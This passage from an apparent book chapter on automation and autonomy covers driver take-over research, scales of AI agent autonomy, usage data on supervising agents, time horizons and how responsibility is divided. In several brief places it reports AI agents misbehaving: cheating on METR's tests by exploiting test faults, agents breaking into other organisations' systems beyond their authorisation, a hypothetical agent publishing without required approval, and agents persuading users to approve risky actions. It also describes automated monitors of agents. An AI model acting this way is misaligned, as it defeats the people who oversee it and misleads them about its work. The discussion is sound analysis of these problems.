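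Some current machines return control so often that their users need no such exercise. *Humans intervened every 9 minutes in AAA test of driver assists*, a news report, describes a road test by the American motoring organisation AAA in which each car covered an average of 342 miles in 16.2 hours. In traffic jams, a "notable event" occurred every 9.1 minutes on average, and 85 per cent of these required the driver to intervene, or about one intervention every 11 minutes. A driver who doesn't have to intervene for a month gets far less practice. Yet frequent failures may not keep people alert, since some of the inattentive participants in 1993 had an unreliable routine.

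### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Experiments have differed in how much automation people can have before they recover badly from a failure, so Onnasch and her colleagues averaged the rank correlations from 18 experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance of the main task by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
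| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The figure for routine performance is much firmer than the others. Onnasch and her colleagues tested each average only in the direction they expected, and the results for recovery and awareness were just significant (p = 0.031 and 0.049). Testing for an effect in either direction would have roughly doubled both p-values, to above the usual limit of 0.05.

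The most useful finding for a designer is that the damage occurs when automation goes from only gathering and analysing information to also choosing what to do. In six experiments that compared the two, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues conclude that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same research group as the meta-analysis. The −0.90 figure is therefore a weak basis for a general rule, though it is a good reason to look for the effect elsewhere.

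A later experiment on military flying gives the rule some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with a computer that found and identified the target but let them decide whether to release the weapon. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and tracked more accurately than pilots who worked manually. But because the experiment tested monitoring, it doesn't show how well the pilots would have coped with a breakdown.

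Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the data, and they also object in principle to such predictions. In their view, complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, and the plants' behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can deduce from a table of correlations. They would rather study such workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their objection is a reason not to read −0.34 as a forecast for a nuclear control room, but it gives no reason to expect operators there to recover well. A designer who has to decide before any such study exists will still want to know which direction the evidence points.

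The designer can set out the decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses. Let b be the gain from extra automation on a flight without a failure, p the chance of a failure, and c the additional harm when an operator who has lost track must cope with it. The extra automation is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · b > p · c

Suppose the automation brings a benefit b of 1 on each flight where it works and does harm c of 100 on each flight where it fails, which is one in 50. The expected gain is 0.98 and the expected harm is 2, so the team should do without it. The manufacturer then cuts failures to one flight in 200. If c stayed at 100, the expected harm would fall to 0.5 and the automation would be worth having. But if the operator now watches so much less closely that each failure does 300 of harm, the expected harm is 1.5, still more than the gain. Improving the machine's reliability can therefore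 bring less benefit than it would if the operator stayed as attentive as before.

### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have measured the return of control most often in cars. The car sounds or displays a *take-over request*, or an event on the road requires the driver to act. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, chooses a response, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and steers or brakes. *Take-over time* runs from the request or event until she first steers or brakes.

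*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. People braked within a second when they only had to respond to a conspicuous red stop sign, but took nearly 20 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

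Much of this variation reflects how soon people needed to act. In studies that compared a short time limit with a long one, drivers with more time took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over. They may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a slower take-over can be better. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though reactions generally slow with age. They suggest that take-over times reflect what people choose to do at least as much as what they can do.

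Take-over time also ends too early to show whether the driver has regained control. Many studies stop timing when she turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who looks up from a film, sees brake lights and wrenches the wheel meets this criterion at once, but she may not have seen the lorry in the next lane, and the car may swerve for several seconds before she steadies it. In several studies in the meta-analysis, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too sharply. To tell whether a driver has regained stable control, experimenters need other measures, such as how hard the car swerved and how close it came to a collision. To find out what she understood, they need to ask her or test whether she noticed the lorry.

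A mean take-over time is even less informative about the slowest drivers. Two groups of 100 drivers could both have a mean of 2.72 seconds, one because everybody takes 2.72 seconds and the other because 95 drivers take 2.3 seconds and five take 10.7. If the car will hit an obstacle after seven seconds, only those five crash. A published mean can leave them out, because studies excluded participants who failed to react at all and so had no take-over time. Without its five slowest drivers, the second group would have a mean of 2.3 seconds and would look safer than the first.

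*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) describes collisions as outliers in the distribution of take-over times. The mean gives some indication of the spread, because conditions with slower averages also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). But this correlation describes ordinary variation, and Zhang and colleagues point out that real accidents may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of drivers who have fallen asleep. For this reason, they refuse to name a time limit that would be safe for everyone. The average study had about 35 participants, too few to reliably capture responses that occur once in 100,000 cases.

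### Warnings, time, displays, training and monitoring

Engineers reply that slow or clumsy take-overs are a design problem, and some remedies do work. The simplest is to request the take-over with sound or vibration, since a driver reading her phone can easily miss a purely visual request. In the few studies that made the comparison, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner on average with sound or vibration than with a purely visual request. Further refinements seem to make little difference to speed. Requests that indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten take-over times, although they might improve what drivers do next.

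A warning can help only if the system detects that the driver needs to take over. In one experiment, drivers supervised an assisted-driving system that gave no warning before a hazard. A third of them responded late or not at all and crashed, and those who had to keep their hands on the wheel did no better than the others. In a companion experiment, a system that drivers did not have to supervise prompted them to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and all of them did. The two experiments used different kinds of automation, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, the crashes among drivers with their hands on the wheel show that physical readiness helps little when a driver does not expect to have to act.

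The evidence for giving people more time is stronger. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which listed the average take-over time for each of the four most common time limits. Subtracting each average from its limit gives the time left over.

| Time limit | Average take-over time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
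| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

With the longest time limit, which was four seconds longer than the shortest, drivers took over 1.9 seconds later on average and had 2.1 seconds more to spare. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) also cites the finding that longer limits are associated with slower take-overs and better performance. Reviewers differ on how much time is enough. One considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another thought ten seconds adequate. Warning drivers earlier requires longer-range sensors or cars that exchange data about obstacles. Zhang and colleagues would rather see engineers work on these than on new kinds of alarm.

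The case for better displays rests more on theory. If people recover badly because they have lost track of the machine, a display that makes its state easy to grasp should help. Onnasch and her colleagues checked whether the type of display changed results across the experiments they had collected, and found no effect. But they had too few experiments to detect a modest benefit, so they did not conclude that displays are useless.

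Drivers took over about one second faster the second time than the first. This may overstate how much training can help, since the second take-over usually came soon after the first and people were probably expecting it. Being able to anticipate a request alone made them about half a second faster. Letting people experience a failure before they rely on the machine might be more relevant training, and earlier research found that this changes how they use it. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so their participants met their first failure unprepared, as many real users probably do.

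Driver monitoring, usually with a camera aimed at the face, can detect some of the conditions that slow people down most. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average take-over, and having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested closed eyes. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could tell her to put it down or warn her earlier. Zhang and colleagues would forbid hand-held devices wherever an urgent take-over is possible. But a camera can't show whether a driver with her eyes on the road has understood what she sees. The 1996 flight experiment monitored people more directly, by checking whether they were noticing failures and giving the task back to those who weren't.

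Nearly all these figures for drivers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency for every participant without hurting anyone, but the lack of danger may make people slower to respond. Participants also know that they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen within the hour, which probably makes them quicker than a commuter who hasn't had to take over for weeks. These opposing biases may not cancel out, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute times. If holding a phone slows people in a simulator, it very likely slows them on the road too, but the delay may be longer or shorter than 1.33 seconds.

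## Autonomy of AI agents in use

The user of an AI agent can change who does what with a sentence, a setting or a key press, and may do so many times an hour, while a driver can switch only between the modes that her car's manufacturer built. The companies that run the agents can record these changes, so researchers have evidence from ordinary work as well as simulators.

The language model inside an AI agent only produces text. Ordinary code around the model turns some of this text into actions through *tools*, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. The code then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step. This cycle continues until the agent finishes or asks a question, or until someone stops it.

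Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the payment page of an online ticket shop. She can shape its autonomy in four ways:

- Her *instructions* set the goal and may settle some of the details. "Find out why cards fail" leaves more to the agent than "correct the date format on line 40".
- *Permissions* determine which tools and files the agent can use.
- *Approvals* make the agent wait for her before it takes an action.
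- *Interruptions* let her stop it partway through and redirect it.

Instructions and permissions are advance control. Approvals put her in the loop, and the ability to interrupt puts her on the loop.

The user can also be another program. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised agent is that agent's user. The person who typed the question has no direct control over the second agent and may not know it exists.

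### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate all five with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
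| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user about direction and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
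| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision on a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Read the activity log and press an emergency stop |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than it had for the rescue drone, whose operator might fill any of these roles. Even the observer at Level 5 can stop the agent, so Level 5 would not count as autonomous under the EU's drone regulation if that regulation applied to software.

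The model, the tools and the computer are the same in every row. This is Feng and colleagues' main argument for treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. The distinction is close to the one between self-directedness and self-sufficiency. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may process figures all day without supervision.

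Like the older scales, the levels work best when applied to one function at a time. The ticket-shop agent could be at Level 4 for editing code and Level 1 for deciding which faults to repair. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, shows that their labels can easily mislead. On one scale it covers, the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

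Feng and colleagues propose using an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If it passes, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on, until it passes. Suppose an agent scores 70 per cent alone, 85 per cent with approvals and 95 per cent with consultation. It is at Level 3 if the pass mark is 90, Level 4 if it is 80 and Level 5 if it is 65. A better model could also move the agent up a level even if it involves its user in the same way.

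This test therefore measures self-sufficiency, while the definition concerns how much direction the designers built in. The test would suit a buyer who wants to know how much help an agent needs, but it is less suitable for the *autonomy certificates* that Feng and colleagues also propose, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To certify an agent, the tester has to find out whether it consults its user when it should, even on tasks it could complete alone.

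A certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. Feng and colleagues caution against reading too much into the difference between neighbouring levels. If a Level 4 agent can earn money after a single click of approval, its risks are similar to those of a Level 5 agent that needs no click. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless uses all five levels for managing risk and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

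### Profiles and code inspection

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality (the range of roles and tasks in which it works well). Each dimension is rated separately, much as in ALFUS. A program that trades one currency all night without supervision would have high autonomy and low generality. An assistant that can draft contracts and plan holidays but waits for approval at each step would have low autonomy and high generality. Feng and colleagues' scale could place the trading program above the assistant, but it would not show that the assistant can do far more kinds of work.

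Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent without running it. They inspect its orchestration code, the ordinary program that calls the model and connects it to tools, and rate the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspection takes few resources and avoids the danger of running an untested agent. It can show, for example, that an agent has access to a payment system and that the code doesn't require approval before a payment.

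Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, supports their objection. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but many users switch the approvals off. An inspector who looked only at the default settings would wrongly conclude that people supervise every step.

### How people supervise Claude Code

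Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code and how other companies' agents use Anthropic's models. The company can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but it sees only separate *tool calls* (single uses of a tool) from other companies' agents. It analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls. Anthropic's model Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

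A *turn* runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then falling somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust, their choice of tasks and product improvements contributed as well as the models' abilities.

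Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so seems less autonomous by this measure. Anthropic also infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. This may be true, but short turns are weak evidence for it. A programmer who asks for a one-line correction gets a short turn because the task is short, not because she is limiting the model's autonomy.

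Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also stopped it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so she rarely has to interrupt. Once she stops approving, interruption becomes her main way of correcting the agent. A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Let a be the share of work done without approvals, x the interruption rate in that work and y the rate in the rest:

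Overall interruption rate = a · x + (1 − a) · y

If x and y were the same for new and experienced users, the published figures would require

0.2x + 0.8y = 5 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 9

which gives x = 21 and y = 1. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often when they were not approving each action. This is only a rough estimate, since Anthropic counts approvals by session and interruptions by turn. Still, the ratio is so large that other causes probably contributed. Anthropic suggests two: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and they may have a better sense of when to step in. People who found the agent troublesome may also have given up long before their 750th session.

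More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. In Claude's classification of the reasons, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help to continue alone. The study shows that experienced users remain active, but it can't show that they catch more of the errors that matter, because it doesn't count the mistakes users missed, which the flight-simulator experiments on complacency did measure.

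Claude Code also stops on its own to hand decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval. Anthropic warns that the agent may have asked some unnecessary questions and may not have stopped at the right moments. But the division of work clearly depends on more than the user's settings. Anthropic calls autonomy "not a fixed property of a model or system" and attributes it to the model, the user and the product together.

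Among other companies' agents, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on complex ones. All the figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none. But a company may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so one that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single refund.

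Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The friction is plausible, given how many users turn approvals off. But the study didn't compare the harm done with and without approvals, and Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before using them, while a payment or a medical instruction may leave no time for a correction.

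### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures for how long AI agents can work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon does not measure how long the agent runs or how long anyone would leave it unsupervised.

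According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the agent alone for four hours.

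Anthropic compares METR's estimate for its model Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest Claude Code turns at the time, about 42 minutes. The first figure is how long the work would take a human and the second is how long the agent runs, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure unused ability. An agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. METR's estimate also covers only what the model can do alone on a particular set of tasks, with no human help and no real consequences. A Claude Code turn ends whenever the user steps in, so its length depends partly on how much freedom people give the agent.

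The horizon has also become harder to measure. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. The next month, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting a forbidden shortcut as success raises the horizon, even though the agent hasn't done the task its testers set.

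METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' abilities in AI research. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially on much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

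Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. He points out that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Company data is also biased, because people choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. This could explain some of the slow growth, but Naam's point about tidy tasks is consistent with METR's own results on judgement.

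### How much research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on agents in their own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's index, which uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It put over 90 per cent at AL3 or above in August and found no area at AL5.

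"Leads" is a generous word when people choose the goal and supervise the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses an even stronger verb, "drives". The rise since February may also exaggerate the change, since a small improvement can move a task from AL3 to AL4. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from its internal messages and documents.

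Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September. The index gives a very different impression, but the two figures are compatible because writing code is only one part of a research task. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work.

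OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's own classifier judged whether tasks succeeded and estimated how long they would take a person, and the figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

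People may intervene even when an agent would have succeeded without help. Suppose agents succeeded in 70 of 100 tasks and people intervened in 40 of those 70. Assuming no intervention did harm, the agents would have succeeded alone in at least 30 tasks and at most 70. OpenAI's figure therefore can't be compared with METR's unaided success rate, but it does show that people still took part in most of the successful work of this length. OpenAI adds that people set the research priorities and that high-level planning accounts for only a tiny share of what its agents write.

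Later evidence suggests that human attention is now scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers an internal Anthropic study from October, in which agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring. A Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. In the terms used for robots, these employees may be running more agents than their fan-out allows, though some of the waiting probably happened while they were on breaks or asleep.

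The index and OpenAI's intervention figures are self-reported. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because researchers used AI as an assistant, and that people remained in control. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This supports Anthropic's statement that it has not reached AL5, but it doesn't confirm the 26 per cent figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work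 harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

### Autonomy granted, exercised and taken

The figures on approvals and AI-led work describe freedom that people gave to agents. In 2026, however, some agents went beyond what their developers had authorised and broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused part of its training as a result.

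Suppose the ticket-shop programmer lets her agent read files, edit the payment page and run tests without asking, but requires approval before it publishes anything. The agent reads the files, edits the page, skips the tests and publishes the new version unasked. If P is the set of actions she permits without approval and D the set of actions the agent takes without approval, then

- *autonomy granted* is P: reading, editing and testing
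- *autonomy exercised* is the overlap of P and D: reading and editing
- *autonomy taken* is whatever is in D but not in P: publishing.

The ticket-shop agent had permission to publish, but only after she agreed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to act. At its level A2, an agent may take a consequential action only after the required approval, and at A3 it may do so alone within set limits. The ticket-shop agent had A2 for publishing but acted as if it had A3. Deleting the customer database would have gone further, because the agent had no permission to do that at all.

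On the relational view, the ticket-shop agent was autonomous from the programmer in publishing, because it published without her direction. The schema of Mercier and colleagues describes who directed what, and it counts freedom whether or not anyone granted it. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent's level of autonomy stays the same when it fails to wait for approval, because its designers meant it to wait. Someone investigating the failure would need both descriptions, since the fault is the difference between what the agent did and what it was designed to do.

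Agents can also take autonomy they were not granted, which limits the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can decide how much freedom to grant an agent of any ability, but whether it stays within those limits depends on its training and on the barriers around it. A more capable agent may get past a barrier that would stop a weaker one. The relational view describes what such an agent has taken and from whom, but engineers have to examine the agent itself to predict whether it will take autonomy.

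Much of the monitoring that keeps agents within their limits is now automated. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action of Anthropic's internal research agents before it happens. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, and their count excludes any violations the monitor missed.

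Records of approval can also hide a loss of control. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The log would then record that the user had granted the agent autonomy, although she hardly knew what she was granting. Vague instructions cause a similar problem without any persuasion. If the programmer writes "get the payment page working by tonight" and has set no rule about publishing, the agent may have the access it needs to publish the page, but it isn't clear that she has authorised it to do so.

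## Dividing responsibility between operators, developers and commanders

Suppose the ticket-shop agent publishes its new payment page one evening, and the page charges 300 customers twice. The programmer had told the agent to get the page working by that night. Her manager had told her to stop approving every step because it took too long. One company trained the model, and another built the agent around it and included a switch that lets users turn off all approvals. Each can point to what the others did. A customer who asks who is responsible may get several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings.

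### Kinds of responsibility

Writers on the subject distinguish several kinds of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Causal responsibility* is how much a person's choices contributed to an outcome. *Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position, such as driver or commander. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame. Most philosophers think it depends on whether she had control over her actions and whether she knew, or should have known, what might follow. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, concerns whether a court can punish her or make her pay.

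A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. A driver whose tyre bursts without warning helps cause the crash but deserves no blame. The ticket shop may have to refund its customers even if nobody there did anything wrong. The manager is responsible for the website because of her job, even on days when she has no influence over it.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a mismatch between role and causal responsibility that automation makes more common. An operator keeps the duty to prevent harm even after losing most of her influence over whether it happens. Her employer may have given her the duty without the authority to act. She may have the authority but be unable to use it because the machine is too opaque to understand. Or she may be free to overrule every decision but hardly affect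 the results, because she rarely has information that the machine lacks.

### Where control goes when a machine decides

McFarland argues in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* that the legally difficult machines are those programmed to make decisions that the law regulates. A drone that corrects its balance in the wind takes work away from its operator, but the law does not regulate each correction, as it does the decision about whether an object is a lawful target. A soldier aiming a rifle makes that decision herself. When engineers program a weapon to make it, control of the decision moves, in McFarland's view, from the soldier to the people who develop and deploy the weapon, and responsibility moves with it.

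Liivoja and Väljataga come to a similar view in the introduction to their book. They write that attention shifts to states, commanders and developers, who are far from the moment of use but better placed to foresee and influence what the machine will do. They also treat the choice to use a particular machine in particular circumstances as a human judgement for which the person who made it can be held responsible. The commander therefore keeps a large share of the control even if she never touches the machine, since she decides whether it suits the place and time.

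The argument is persuasive for a single decision that engineers automate permanently. It is harder to apply when the allocation changes during the work. Suppose the programmer switches off approvals at two o'clock and writes her instruction at five. At half past five a test fails, the agent asks whether to carry on, and she clicks "yes" while talking on the phone. At six the agent publishes the page. An investigator who looks only at six o'clock would find that the programmer had no part in the decision to publish. But at half past five she briefly had a related decision to make, though she hardly noticed it, and at two she had followed her manager's instructions to give up the chance to review everything that followed.

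Because control can shift between human and machine, an investigator has to ask who controlled which function, and when. In his chapter for Liivoja and Väljataga, McFarland notes that a system which normally runs unaided may refer a decision to its operator if something unexpected happens. Working out how much control the system and the operator each had over a particular action, he writes, "may be a complex process".

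A second difficulty with the idea that responsibility moves with control is that the control an operator loses does not always pass to someone else. For instance, developers who train a network determine less of what the machine will do than developers who write its rules by hand. If the operator has given up a decision and the developers have only partly taken it over, there may be nobody who controls the rest.

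### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn and can go on changing while people use them. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. The argument for such gaps runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
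2. Some machines act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
3. For some of the harms these machines cause, neither the developers nor the commander nor the operator had enough control or foresight.
4. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for those harms.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible for deaths the weapon causes. The more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the programmers or the officer determine whom it attacks, and punishing a machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that justice in war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

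Most replies dispute the third premise. People control a trained machine in advance by choosing its examples, tests and limits, and they can be at fault for an individual error without foreseeing it. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is to blame if it bites, even though she couldn't have said whom it would bite. Similarly, a developer who knows that her drone often misses people in unusual clothing shares the blame when it misses one, and so does a commander who knows this and sends it anyway.

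This reply removes many supposed gaps, but some cases remain. A rare error can kill someone even if the developers tested the machine thoroughly, the commander kept within the tested conditions, and the operator watched carefully. They all took a reasonable risk, and none of them seems to be at fault for the death. A well-maintained lift occasionally fails too, and people call that an accident. The gap is more troubling when the machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as shooting soldiers who are surrendering. Calling that an accident seems inadequate, even if everyone involved was careful.

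In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and some weapons have a limited kind of agency, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But he argues that they act in collaboration with people who set the goals, supervise the machine and can change how it works. He would look for responsibility among the humans in charge of that collaboration. This fits the relational view of autonomy and gives an investigator a starting point. It is less helpful when different people are in charge of different functions, or when the supervisor could not really have supervised the machine.

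Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The practice includes asking people to explain themselves, demanding that they put things right, and judging their character. People can do much of this even when nobody had full control. If a victim's family wants an explanation and a safer machine, Tigard's answer may satisfy them. But Matthias could agree that somebody will always have to explain and still maintain that nobody deserves blame, so the disagreement is partly about how much "responsible" has to mean.

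Maximilian Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that harms caused by AI leave us with too many responsible people. The practical problem is then how to deal with all of them. In the ticket shop, for example, the manager, the programmer and two companies all made choices that led to the double charges.

A model from psychology that Douer and Meyer discuss helps to make this abundance precise. It gives each person a causal score for a particular event:

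Score = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would make this person's choice decisive. Suppose the customers would have paid only once if the manager had left the approvals alone, or if the programmer had forbidden publishing, or if the agent's maker had blocked it. Each choice was already decisive, so N is 0 for all three people and each scores 1. Now suppose two managers had told the programmer to drop the approvals, and either instruction would have been enough. One manager's choice becomes decisive only if the other's changes, so N is 1 for both managers and each scores 1/2.

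In the first case the scores add up to 3, so causal responsibility is not a fixed total, and finding a fault in the agent's maker does not reduce the programmer's score. Blame need not be divided among people either, although a court that orders compensation has to divide the amount owed. This strengthens Kiener's position, but the scores measure only causal responsibility, so a score doesn't establish that a careful developer whose choice happened to be decisive did anything wrong.

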